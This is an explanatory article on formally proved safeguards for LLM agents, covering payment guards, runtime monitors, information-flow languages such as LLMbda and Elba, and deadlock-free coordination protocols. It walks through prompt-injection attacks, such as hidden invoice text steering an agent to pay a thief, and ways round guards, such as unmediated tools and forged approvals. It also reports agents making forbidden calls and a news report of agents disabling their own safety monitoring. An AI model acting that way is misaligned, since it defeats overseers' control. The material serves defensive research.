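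A language model that always gave the same reply to the same prompt would still be unpredictable. Engineers can predict what a flight controller will do because they have equations for how its output changes with its input. If it behaves well at 200 knots and at 210, they can use those equations to work out what to expect at 205. Nobody has such equations for how a language model's reply depends on the wording of its prompt. If the electrician adds a friendly sentence to the invoice, the prompt is new, and the model's reply to the old prompt is no guarantee of its reply to this one. An agent that reads a live inbox will rarely see exactly the same prompt twice.

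Repeatability could even help an attacker. Someone with access to the same model could try thousands of wordings for a false invoice and keep one that makes the model order the transfer. If they could also reproduce the rest of the prompt, they would know in advance that the wording would work, whereas it might work only some of the time against a model that chooses at random.

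## The case for guards proved against every possible model output

An engineer can prove how the program around a model will handle the model's replies without being able to predict them. For example, a guard that approves or blocks payments is an ordinary program, usually a small one, that can respond to a request in only a few ways. If every response preserves a rule, the rule holds whatever the model writes.

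The argument is a proof by induction. Take a statement $I$ about the system's state, such as "the agent has made no more payments than the user has approved". The engineer has to show two things:

$$I(s_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(s_n) \Rightarrow I(s_{n+1}) \ \text{ for every possible input } i_n$$

The first part means that the statement is true before the first step. The second means that no step can make it false, whatever the model and the outside world supply. The statement therefore remains true after any number of steps, which makes it an *invariant*.

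An invariant proved against every possible model output covers even the replies that a model gives a probability of one in a billion. No sequence of replies can break it, so the probability of a violation is zero whatever the model's output distribution. Testing can't provide this guarantee. Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of fraudulent payments, each independently of the others. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, and an attacker who studies the filter will do better than that. An invariant holds however many attempts the attacker makes. It also holds if the model is replaced, because the proof doesn't depend on the model.

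*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Its example is an agent that looks for security holes in a client's website. The contract allows the agent to send only two kinds of web request, only to the client's own hosts, and no more than 10,000 in total. The agent may report its findings only to a single dashboard. A monitor checks each proposed action against the contract and the actions already taken. It refuses the request if the client's site redirects the agent to a host outside the contract, or if the agent, following instructions hidden in a page, tries to send its findings to an attacker.

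The proof holds for any list of proposed actions, including one from an agent trying to break the contract. The monitor adds an action to the record of completed actions only if it satisfies the contract. The proof assistant Lean checked the reasoning. But the theorem is true almost by construction, because the monitor's test is the contract itself. A proof is more informative when the code and the rule look different, as in the next example.

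### One payment for each approval

The two-line approval monitor described earlier let one approval license every later payment. A guard that uses up each approval needs three equations:

```
have    = approve or (false -> pre left);
execute = request and have;
left    = have and not execute;
```

At each step, the input `approve` is true if the user approves a payment, and `request` is true if the model outputs a payment request. `have` is true if an approval is available, either new or left over from an earlier step. The payment goes through if `execute` is true, and `left` is true if an approval remains unused. The equations pass Scade's four checks, and the only past value they store is `left`, which is either true or false.

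Here is the guard over six steps, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `approve` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `request` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `false -> pre left` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `have` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `execute` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `left` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
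| Payments so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The model outputs a payment request at every step but one. The guard blocks the payment at step 0 because nobody has approved anything, and at step 3 because the payment at step 2 used up the approval. At step 4, an approval and a request arrive together, and the payment goes through immediately.

Six steps prove nothing about the seventh, so the general claim needs the induction. Let $a_n$, $h_n$, $e_n$ and $l_n$ be the values of `approve`, `have`, `execute` and `left` at step $n$, again as 1 or 0. Let $A_n$ be the number of approvals up to and including step $n$, and $P_n$ the number of payments. The claim is that payments so far plus `left` never exceed approvals so far:

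$$P_n + l_n \le A_n$$

Before the first step, all three numbers are zero and the claim holds. Now suppose that it holds after step $n-1$. The second and third equations of the guard mean that an available approval is either used or left over, so $e_n + l_n = h_n$. By the first equation, an available approval is either new or left over from the previous step, so $h_n \le a_n + l_{n-1}$. Putting these together gives

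$$P_n + l_n = P_{n-1} + h_n \le P_{n-1} + l_{n-1} + a_n \le A_{n-1} + a_n = A_n$$

The claim therefore also holds after step $n$. Since $l_n$ is never negative, the number of payments never exceeds the number of approvals. The model controls only `request`, which does not appear in the calculation. The value of `request` determines whether an available approval is used or kept, and the sum is the same in both cases.

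The proof fails without the term $l_n$. In a state with one approval, one payment and `left` still true, payments don't exceed approvals, yet the next request would produce a second payment. The guard can never reach such a state, but a step-by-step proof can't exclude it unless the invariant excludes it. Finding an invariant strong enough that every step preserves it is often the hard part.

Software can do some of this work. *Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* (2026) explains that an engineer can write the rule in Lustre too, as a *synchronous observer*, a node that watches another node's inputs and outputs and has one output, which should always be true. For the payment guard, the observer would keep the two counts and compare them. It can run alongside the guard during tests, or a model checker such as Kind 2 can try to prove that its output never becomes false.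 A verified compiler such as Vélus could then extend the result from the equations to the machine code.

### Tightening the guard

The proof covers only the number of payments the agent makes, not who receives them. Suppose the user approves £240 for the electrician, and text hidden in the invoice makes the model request £240 for a thief. An approval is available and `request` is true, so the guard sends the money to the thief. The invariant still holds because there was one approval and one payment.

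The guard can prevent this by storing what the user approved and comparing it with what the model requests:

```
held    = if approve then approved_order else (no_order -> pre held);
execute = request and have and (order = held);
```

Here `order` is the payee and amount in the model's request, and `approved_order` is the payee and amount that the user saw. The earlier proof needs no changes because it relies on an available approval being either used or left over, which stays true whatever extra conditions `execute` has to meet.

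*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for tool calls that restricts approvals further. Each approval is tied to one action with its exact arguments, the details on the user's screen, and the version of the company's database at that moment, and it becomes invalid if any of these changes. The guard also marks the approval as used before it sends the call, so if the bank's reply never arrives, the agent can't use the same approval to pay again.

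LeanGuard's rules are programs in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The researchers separately defined each rule's meaning in temporal logic and proved that the running code allows an action only if it satisfies that definition. They then tested the guard on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with five open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Without the guard, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, and with it they made none. The proof already implied that none would get through, so the experiment mainly confirms that the researchers connected the guard correctly. The 33 calls are more informative because they show that agents break such rules even when nobody is attacking them.

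A guard can also apply its policy perfectly and still let harm through because the policy permits it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a guard that allows payments only to people whom the user has named or who appear in the account's history. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it refused every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent someone already in the history the money the attacker had demanded. A correctness proof for the guard would not have revealed this, because the guard followed its policy.

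At the other extreme, an engineer could replace the second equation with `execute = false`. The proof would still hold, and the agent would never pay anyone. Schneider noted in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a guard that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, and the strictest rule permits nothing. This is why a designer can add the payee check without redoing the proof, but it also means that a useless guard can pass. Real guards can come close to this. On a second benchmark, a read-only version of LeanGuard stopped most attacks but also most of the legitimate tasks that agents would otherwise have finished.

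Researchers who study such guards therefore ask for a second property, transparency. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) requires a guard to be *sound*, meaning that what it lets through always satisfies the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it leaves an event unchanged whenever the rule would still hold. A guard that refuses everything is sound but not transparent, because it also blocks events that would not break the rule.

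The original payment guard isn't transparent either. Suppose the user approves two payments before the model requests any. Since `left` can only be true or false, the second approval changes nothing. The guard allows one payment and refuses the next, although two payments for two approvals would satisfy the rule. Making `left` a whole number fixes this, because payments plus unused approvals then always equal total approvals. The safety proof didn't reveal the problem because a guard can't break a safety rule by refusing too much.

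### Three assumptions outside the proof

The induction relates three streams of true-or-false values. It protects money only if every real payment passes through `execute`, every true value of `approve` comes from the user, and the agent cannot change the guard.

The first of these is complete mediation, which means that every action has to pass through the guard. Yu and colleagues point out that the principle is older than AI agents. If the banking assistant can also open a web browser and log in to the bank, it can make a payment while `execute` is false. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a certain file. The rule works only if the guard recognises every way of sending a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". The guard must also decide before the action happens. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*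 (2026), for example, the monitor holds each action back from the tool until the policy allows it.

Mediation is hardest for agents that type commands into a computer, because the text of a command doesn't show everything it will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes an agent that uploads a harmless status report, overwrites it with a confidential inventory, and uploads the same file again. The two upload commands are identical, but a guard has to allow the first and refuse the second.

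The Tether system runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the real files. It records the command's requests to the operating system, holds back network traffic, and makes the effects permanent only if the policy permits them. Labels mark confidential files, and a copy inherits the label of the original. Tether can't observe what a program does with data internally, so it treats whatever the program writes as something that may derive from anything the program has read.

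On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked every attack that was in scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues excluded attacks that work through things Tether doesn't trace, such as databases and background programs, and attacks that break no rule about the flow of data. The perfect score is therefore partly due to these exclusions, although Tether can refuse all access to an untraced database.

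An agent can do harm without calling a tool, as when a medical assistant tells a patient to ignore an allergy. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks whose harm lay in the agent's written reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel conversations with the guard, compared with 41.0% without it. A designer could send replies through the guard as well, but the guard would then need a rule that defines harmful advice.

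The second assumption is that approvals are genuine. If the scaffolding relies on the model to report them, the model controls both inputs and can empty the account without violating the invariant. LeanGuard's design takes confirmations from a separate, trusted screen and ignores any claim of approval in an email or web page. But its theorem doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the τ²-bench experiments, another language model stood in for the screen. When the researchers audited conversations flagged by a second check, they found that this model had generated some confirmations incorrectly.

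Missing information can do similar damage. Suppose a rule forbids payments to anyone on a list of known fraudsters. If the list fails to load and the program treats it as empty, every fraudster passes the check. LeanGuard treats missing or malformed data as an error, and it refuses the action if any relevant rule produces an error.

The third assumption is isolation, which in Schneider's account means that the program under guard must not be able to write to the guard's stored state or change its rules. The payment guard's memory is a single true-or-false value, and an agent that could edit the file containing it could grant itself approvals. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while doing coding work.

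Isolation depends on a lot of software that nobody has proved correct. Sistla and colleagues list what Tether's guarantee relies on, including the core of the operating system, the tracing software, the network proxy and the program that infers each command's effects. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks on the operating system itself. Relying on this software is still better than trusting the model, because engineers have decades of experience testing and repairing operating systems. But the payment guard's three equations are a very small part of what has to work.

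### What a guard can enforce

Schneider asked which rules a guard could enforce if all these assumptions held. He considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has access only to the steps taken so far, called the trace, and this limits it in three ways. It has to evaluate each trace without comparing it to what the program might have done instead. It can't allow a violation that later steps might repair, because the program may stop first. And it can only enforce rules whose violations show up after a finite number of steps. Rules that fit within all three limits are safety properties.

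Schneider described these guards as *security automata*, machines with a set of states and a list of permitted moves between them. The automaton reads each step just before the program takes it. If the list contains no move for that step, the program stops. The original payment guard corresponds to an automaton with two states:

| Current state | If the user approves | If the agent tries to pay |
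|---|---|---|
| No approval left | Move to "approval left" | No permitted move |
| Approval left | Stay | Allow it and move to "no approval left" |

The payment guard refuses the step and lets the agent continue, whereas Schneider's automaton stops the program. Schneider showed that this extra option does not let guards enforce any additional rules.

In one of his examples, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A guard can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can respond by doing nothing. Guaranteed service is a liveness property, so a guard of this kind can't enforce it. Similarly, a guard can stop the banking assistant from paying anyone except the electrician, but it can't make the assistant pay the electrician.

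Adding a time limit to a rule doesn't ensure that the required action happens. "The electrician gets paid within twenty steps" is a safety property, and a guard can enforce it by stopping the agent before step twenty-one. The rule then holds because there is no twenty-first step, but the electrician is still unpaid. "Within twenty seconds" is also a safety property, but a guard can't enforce it even by stopping the agent, because time keeps passing.

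An agent's message reveals a password if a different password would have led to a different message. A guard can't determine this from a single trace, so to protect secrecy it has to enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages once the agent has read the password. Tether's labels are a less drastic version of this approach, but they also block some harmless runs.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies guards with more powers. An edit automaton can stop the program, suppress one action while the program continues, or insert an action of its own. David and colleagues note that such monitors can handle some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose a rule requires every order for building materials to be eventually followed by a deposit. A guard could hold each order until the agent pays the deposit, then release the two together. But if the agent never pays,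 the guard holds the order forever. The user then gets no materials, even though the rule is satisfied because no order went out.

A guard that can insert actions could get around this by paying the electrician itself, but only if it knew whom to pay, how much, and whether the work was finished. Working that out is the job the user gave to the agent. Insertion works best when one response is known in advance to be safe, such as braking in the driving coach. The guards that Pinisetty and colleagues designed for synchronous programs can't pause the system, so they replace a forbidden signal with a permitted one, and if several are permitted, they may choose any of them. An arbitrary choice may be acceptable for some on-off signals, but not for deciding which permitted payee receives the electrician's money.

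More powerful guards can't remove the basic obstacle to proving that a task will be finished. The proof for the payment guard covers every possible model output because it assumes nothing about the model. One possible output is a closing message at the first step with no tool call, and the scaffolding stops after that message. Unless the guard can make the payment itself, no proof that covers this output can guarantee that the electrician gets paid.

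## The case for programming agents in languages with proved properties

A guard on payments can check the order that the model requests, but it can't check whether the account number came from the user's address book or from a stranger's email. A confirmation screen lets the user check a single payment, but an agent that works through a hundred emails produces thousands of intermediate values, and no user would approve them one by one. Tether labels data too, but it can't track a value inside a program.

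Some researchers therefore want the guarantee to come from the language in which developers write the whole agent. The language's rules would track where each value came from, both in the scaffolding and in any code the model writes. A proof about the language covers every program written in it, so each new agent gets the guarantee without a new proof.

The forerunner of this approach is CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools, and only returns values such as a date or a sum. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a program before the agent opens any email, so an attacker's email can't change the plan. An interpreter then runs the program,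 records each value's source, and blocks the value from any tool whose policy excludes that source. Computer scientists call this labelling and restriction of data *information-flow control*.

CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in the tracking where information could pass between parts of the system without its label. They designed a language, LLMbda, in which they could prove that such gaps don't exist.

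### A language for conversations

LLMbda (which rhymes with "lambda") extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that logicians use to study computation. It adds the conversation with the model, a list of messages, and four operations on that list:

- `send e` computes the value of `e` and adds it to the conversation as text.
- `recv` asks the model to reply to the conversation so far, adds the reply, and then runs the reply as a program. A reply of `240` is a very short program whose result is 240, but a reply can also be a long program that calls tools.
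- `fork e` saves a copy of the conversation, runs `e`, restores the copy, and keeps only the result of `e`.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

Every value carries a label, which in the simplest version is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. A value with an empty label is trusted and public. When a program combines two values, the result gets both labels, so adding an untrusted sum to a secret balance gives an untrusted, secret value. The conversation also has a label, which combines the labels of everything the program has sent into it, and the model's replies inherit that label. One untrusted message therefore makes every later reply untrusted. This rule is blunt, but nobody can determine which messages influenced a reply.

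In simplified form, a program that reads the sum from an invoice and tries to pay it might look like this:

```
let invoice = ["U"]:"Please pay £240 for the new fuse box." in
let amount  = fork (let _ = clear in @("What sum does this ask for? " + invoice)) in
let _       = assert ["S"] amount in
send_money "electrician" amount
```

The symbol `@` abbreviates a `send` followed by a `recv`. The line with `assert ["S"]` stops the program if the label of `amount` contains anything other than S, so the sum may be secret but not untrusted. If the conversation starts with the user's request, the program runs as follows:

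| Operation | Conversation afterwards | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The user's request | None |
| `fork` | A copy of the user's request | None |
| `clear` | Empty | None |
| `send` | The question and the invoice | U |
| `recv` | The question, the invoice and the reply "240" | U |
| End of `fork` | The user's request | None |
| `assert` | The program stops, because `amount` has the label U | None |

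Together, `fork` and `clear` serve the same purpose as CaMeL's second model. The invoice never enters the main conversation, so the model's later replies there remain trusted. CaMeL builds this separation into its architecture, whereas an LLMbda programmer can choose where to use it. A check like `assert` would normally be part of the code for `send_money`, where a program written by the model couldn't skip it.

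The labels also control what such a program can do. Suppose the scaffolding asks the model to write a program that carries out the user's request. If the conversation contains only the request, the program is trusted and can make payments. If the conversation also contains the invoice, the program runs under the label U and everything it computes gets that label, so any payment it attempts fails the check, even if the attacker dictated the program word for word.

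Labels also have to account for what a program doesn't do. Suppose a program tells the model that x is false, then, if the user's account is overdrawn, tells it that x is true, and finally asks for x. Whether the account is overdrawn is secret. If it is overdrawn, the second message gives the conversation the label S, so the answer is secret. If it is in credit, the program sends no second message, so the answer "false" would look public even though it reveals the state of the account. LLMbda prevents this by not letting a program send to a public conversation from a branch that depends on a secret, so the overdrawn run stops at the second message.

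### Two runs of the same agent

The main theorem about LLMbda is a form of *noninterference*. It implies that if two runs of the same program with the same model have inputs that differ only in untrusted data, the trusted results don't depend on that difference, except for runs that never finish. With the same exception, public results don't depend on differences in secret data.

Since the model chooses its replies at random, the comparison has to be between probabilities. Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay the electrician £240 and summarise today's emails. In one case the emails are honest, and in the other an attacker has added an instruction to pay a thief. With made-up numbers, the theorem permits these results:

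| Trusted result | Honest emails | Planted instruction | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the electrician | 90% | 72% | 90% |
| The agent asks the user to confirm | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| The agent pays the thief | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 80% | 100% |

In the missing 20% of cases, the planted instruction leads to a forbidden operation and the program stops. The theorem requires that the larger probabilities add up to no more than 1:

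$$\sum_x \max(p_x, q_x) \le 1$$

Here $p_x$ and $q_x$ are the probabilities of result $x$ in the two cases. If the planted instruction made the agent pay the thief 5% of the time, with the other figures unchanged, the last column would total 105%, which the theorem rules out. If the program always finishes in both cases, the two sets of probabilities must be identical.

Garby and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the results can differ:

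$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p_x - q_x| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(d_p + d_q)$$

The terms $d_p$ and $d_q$ are the probabilities that the program doesn't finish. In the table, both sides equal 10%. The limit is weak for an agent that often gets stuck, because two runs that each fail to finish half the time could differ by up to 50%.

The exception for unfinished runs, which researchers call *termination-insensitivity*, is standard for this kind of theorem. It means an attacker can still stop the agent from working, and someone who sees the overdraft program stop learns that the account is overdrawn. A single run reveals little, but the program could reveal much more if other software kept restarting it.

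Real agents also need a way around the rule, since paying an invoice means using a number from an untrusted document. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` operation that relabels untrusted data as trusted. In one example, a model sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, and the category is then endorsed for use in the subject line of the reply. With eight categories, an attacker can influence at most three bits ($\log_2 8 = 3$) and can't insert text of their own. Endorsing an account number would give an attacker far more control. A second theorem shows that even careless use of `endorse` can't turn a secret into public data.

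Neither theorem assumes anything about how the model behaves. The proof assistant Lean checked both, and the interpreter that calls the model is a Lean program covered by the proofs. But the calculus treats tools and data sources as part of the program, while a real bank, for example, is outside the program. Developers therefore still have to label incoming data correctly and put the right checks on each tool.

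### The banking test

To test whether an agent could do useful work under these rules, Garby and colleagues built one called Randori and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Like CaMeL, it asks a model to write a program for each task. The first attempt often fails. If the model used an error message from a run on real data to fix the program, that message might contain an attacker's text, which would make the next program untrusted. Randori therefore has the model test and revise its program on an imaginary bank whose replies are all safe. Only the final version runs on AgentDojo's actual accounts and files.

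The agent attempted 16 tasks three times with each model. The table gives the number completed without an attack, for the two models that the researchers tried with both systems:

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| Randori without `endorse` | Not reported | 26 of 48 |
| CaMeL with its policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL with its policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

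With its labels always enforced, Randori did about as well as CaMeL without policy checks and much better than CaMeL with them. But the margins of error are around 20 percentage points. Randori also implements only some of CaMeL's policies, so part of its advantage may come from having fewer rules.

Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The model's program used `endorse` on the file's contents. Without `endorse`, it could not have paid the forged bill or a genuine one. A label identifies the file a bill came from, but doesn't help distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file.

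The near-perfect score is weaker evidence for the labels than it appears. In two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a program for the user's task. Even with its policy checks off, CaMeL resisted 617 of 622 completed attack runs. Most of the protection on this benchmark therefore comes from writing the program before reading any untrusted data.

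### Checking code before it runs

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use an existing language instead of designing a new one. In their system, Elba, developers write the scaffolding in Haskell and the model must write Haskell too. A Haskell type describes the data a program returns and the *effects* it may have, such as writing to a file. If the scaffolding asks the model for a program of type `Int`, a whole number, the program can calculate but can't have any effects. Suppose someone asks an online calculator to delete every file on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. If the model writes a program that does this, the type checker rejects it before it runs.

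Developers can define types for more specific rules. One of Zhou and colleagues' agents compiles bibliographies, and every entry has to come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. In simplified form, the developer gives the agent three functions:

```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

The first finds papers, the second fetches an entry, and the third writes an entry to the file. Only `dblpFetchBib` can create a value of type `Trusted Bib`, because the library hides the way to make one. The model can sort and filter entries freely, but if it invents an entry and tries to save it, the types don't match. It also can't use Haskell's ordinary command for writing files, because that command's effect type isn't `BibIO`.

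When the scaffolding calls the agent, Elba sends the model the prompt, the available functions and the required type. It checks the program the model returns and runs it only if it has that type. Otherwise, Elba sends the model the error and the model tries again, which happened about once every eight runs on AgentDojo. The program can call another agent, for example to read a search result and decide what to do next. The first agent can give the second a stricter type than its own, but not a looser one.

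In a test with 100 topics, an ordinary agent with a web search tool got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while Elba made no such errors in 925 citations. The types ensure only that each entry came from the database, so a real paper on the wrong subject would still pass.

Under the soundness theorem for this approach, if Haskell's type system guarantees a property for every program of a certain type, the property also holds for programs of that type that call agents. To prove this, Zhou and colleagues replace each agent call with an ordinary function that obtains a program from the model, checks it, and runs it if it passes. The result is a normal Haskell program of the same type, so the existing guarantee applies. Since generated programs may contain further agent calls, the proof uses induction on how deeply the calls are nested.

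The proof treats the model as a fixed function from prompts to programs, though real models vary. "Nondeterminism is irrelevant to the properties we consider in this paper", Zhou and colleagues write. If every program that passes the check keeps its files in one folder, it doesn't matter which one the model writes. Supporters of Lingua Franca want the same recorded inputs to produce the same run, so that engineers can test and replay it. Zhou and colleagues need only that every run stays within limits, which two runs can do in very different ways. They suggest storing the model's replies where an application needs repeatable behaviour.

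Secrecy is a less obvious case because it concerns differences between runs, which random replies also create. The LLMbda theorem therefore compares probabilities. For information-flow control, Elba relies on LIO, an established Haskell library with its own proofs. LIO checks labels while the program runs, so a program can pass the type checker and still stop partway through.

With these rules on, Elba completed 8 to 10 of AgentDojo's 21 workplace-messaging tasks, depending on the model, while CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Without them, Elba completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. Elba took about three times as long, because its agents call the model again after reading data.

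Both systems resisted every attack even with the rules off, so the standard attacks couldn't show what the rules added. Another test simulated the worst case, in which any helper that reads a planted instruction obeys it. Without its rules, Elba resisted between 425 and 621 of the 735 attacks, depending on the model, and completed between 494 and 558 user tasks. With the rules on, it resisted all 735 attacks but completed only between 294 and 351 tasks. This test is better evidence for the language approach than the standard benchmark, because it measures what happens after an attacker has fooled the model.

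### Agents that don't wait forever

A language can also prevent agents from getting stuck. The coordination language of Bollig and colleagues turns one overall description into a program for each agent. Its notation comes from *message sequence charts*, which telecommunications engineers use to specify protocols. In these diagrams, each participant is a vertical line, and each message is an arrow from one line to another.

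The language has messages, local actions, choices and loops. A local action can be a model call, a tool call or a human decision. The language specifies the types of each action's inputs and outputs, but not how the action works internally. One named participant controls each choice or loop.

In the researchers' main example, two models diagnose a patient. A user sends both models the patient's notes and a possible diagnosis, such as sepsis. Each model assesses the notes without seeing the other's opinion. If they disagree, they exchange verdicts and reasons, reconsider, and compare again, until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. The first model controls the loop.

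From this description, the compiler *projects* a program for each participant by keeping only the steps that involve it. The two models' programs look like this:

| Overall description | First model's program | Second model's program |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends the notes | Receive the notes | Receive the notes |
| Both models assess them | Assess | Assess |
| The second model reports its verdict | Receive the verdict and compare | Send the verdict |
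| The first model decides whether to continue | Send "continue" or "stop" | Wait for "continue" or "stop" |
| If "continue": the models exchange reasons | Send, then receive | Receive, then send |
| Both reconsider, and the second reports again | Reconsider, receive and compare | Reconsider, then send |
| If "stop": the user gets the result | Send the agreed verdict or "unknown" | Finish |

The models repeat the "continue" rows until the first model sends "stop". The "continue" and "stop" messages aren't in the overall description. The compiler adds them to signal to the second model whether there will be another round. Without that signal, the second model might wait for a message that never came, or finish while the first model was still waiting for its verdict.

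Bollig and colleagues proved that every partial run of the projected programs can continue to a complete one, and Lean checked the proof. They also proved that complete runs of the separate programs match the overall description once the added messages are removed from the record. The proofs work by induction on the description, so they cover every well-typed description in the language. The compiler does not need to search through possible runs, and each program grows in proportion to the size of the description.

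The theorem assumes that every model call returns and every loop ends. If the second model's provider goes offline, the first model waits indefinitely. The driving coach handled this with a deadline, but this language has no formal treatment of late replies yet.

In a small test, six models had to write descriptions that divided an arithmetic problem among three calculators. The three weakest never produced a valid description within eight attempts. The others produced 28 valid descriptions, all of which ran to completion, but six of them gave the wrong answer. Those six applied a special rule for division by zero to only part of the expression, returning −10 instead of 0. The calculators still exchanged their messages properly, as the proof guaranteed, but the proof did not guarantee a correct answer.

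Some teams want to write protocols in a more general language that allows deadlocks, then check for deadlocks. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses TLA+, a formal notation for systems with many parts running at once. The TLA+ model checker, TLC, explores every order in which the parts could act, within chosen bounds such as at most three waiting messages per channel.

Suppose one agent locks the invoice file and then the ledger, while another locks the ledger and then the invoice file. If each takes its first lock before the other takes its second, both wait forever. TLC finds this sequence and returns it as a *counterexample*. A language model uses the counterexample to repair the protocol, here by making both agents take the locks in the same order. TLC then checks the new version, and the process repeats until TLC finds no violation.

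Claude Opus 4.6 wrote protocols for 48 tasks in this way. Thirty passed the first check, and the rest passed after at most four repairs. Protocols that used only locks always passed the first check, probably because the standard solution is well known. Those that combined messages with retries were harder to get right. In one task, seven agents wrote a survey paper together. The protocol let the coordinator finish while another agent was still revising, which left three more agents stuck. After two repairs, TLC explored 7.7 million states without finding a problem.

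TraceFix copies each agent's part of the checked protocol into its prompt, so the agents don't run the protocol as a program. A monitor blocks messages on undeclared channels but doesn't enforce the order of steps. In 270 runs on 15 tasks, repaired protocols reduced the share of runs that ended in deadlock or endless repetition from 31.1% to 14.1%. Some failures remained because a model with a correct protocol in its prompt can still do the steps in the wrong order.

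Xia and colleagues also tried handing all messages and locks to a central program that follows the protocol exactly. In their main comparison, this reduced such failures from 8.8% to 4.5%, but the share of runs that met every objective fell from 81.5% to 44.7%. The central program could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

### One program that changes the state

Agents can also break a rule together even when none of them breaks it alone. Suppose two agents share a $100,000 budget, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it. If each agent checks the budget before the other has paid, both purchases go through.

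*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes an architecture called Agentic Redux. Each agent sees only its own part of the system's state and can only propose changes. A central program, the meta-agent, works out what the whole state would be after each change and accepts the change only if every rule would still hold. If two agents propose purchases that each fit the budget but together exceed it, the meta-agent accepts only the one it considers first. It records each decision in a log that nobody can edit.

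A human expert writes an *ontology*, a formal description of the things, roles and processes in a field, and a language model derives the agents' roles and the rules from it. One application is billing for drug tests in Arizona, where insurance covers at most one detailed test a week for someone with a recent positive result. If the billing agent doesn't yet have the latest result, it may approve a test that the insurer won't pay for. The meta-agent can check the laboratory and billing records together.

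Sterling's proofs treat an unpredictable run as deterministic by assuming that a list fixes in advance every reply from a model or tool and the order of events. Given that list, the program can behave in only one way. The theorem holds for every possible list, including one written by an attacker. LLMbda's interpreter is similarly a deterministic function that takes the model's replies as input, and Lean checked that drawing those replies at random gives the probabilities in the calculus. Both use determinism to reason about the program, but users may still see different results each time.

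The guarantee does not cover human decisions. When a case needs human judgment, the system passes it to a supervisor, who can approve a change that violates the rules. The proofs also require more trust than those for LLMbda. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix text that contains them, and Sterling reports finding errors in earlier versions. Sterling writes that the final versions "look good to me", which is a weaker assurance than a check by Lean.

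### Different proofs, different things to trust

These systems protect against different failures, so a proof for one is no substitute for a proof for another:

| System | What the proof or check establishes | Which programs it covers | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda (Garby and colleagues) | Untrusted data can't affect trusted results, and secrets can't affect public ones, apart from the exceptions for stopping and `endorse` | Every program in the language, including those the model writes | The labels on incoming data, the checks on tools, each use of `endorse` |
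| Elba (Zhou and colleagues) | Agent calls preserve whatever the type system guarantees | Every program that passes the type checker | Haskell's implementation and the library that defines the types |
| Message sequence charts (Bollig and colleagues) | Agents never deadlock, and complete runs match the description | Every well-typed description | The Python implementation, and that model calls return |
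| TraceFix (Xia and colleagues) | No deadlock or misuse of locks within the bounds | One protocol at a time | The bounds, and that agents follow their prompts |
| Agentic Redux (Sterling) | Every automatic change keeps the rules, and the log is complete | Every well-typed program built on the architecture | The rules, the proofs and the implementation |

A payment assistant written in LLMbda could still deadlock with another agent, and agents that never deadlock could pass an attacker's account number to each other. A developer could in principle get both guarantees by writing a coordination language inside one that tracks labels, but someone would have to prove that the combination works.

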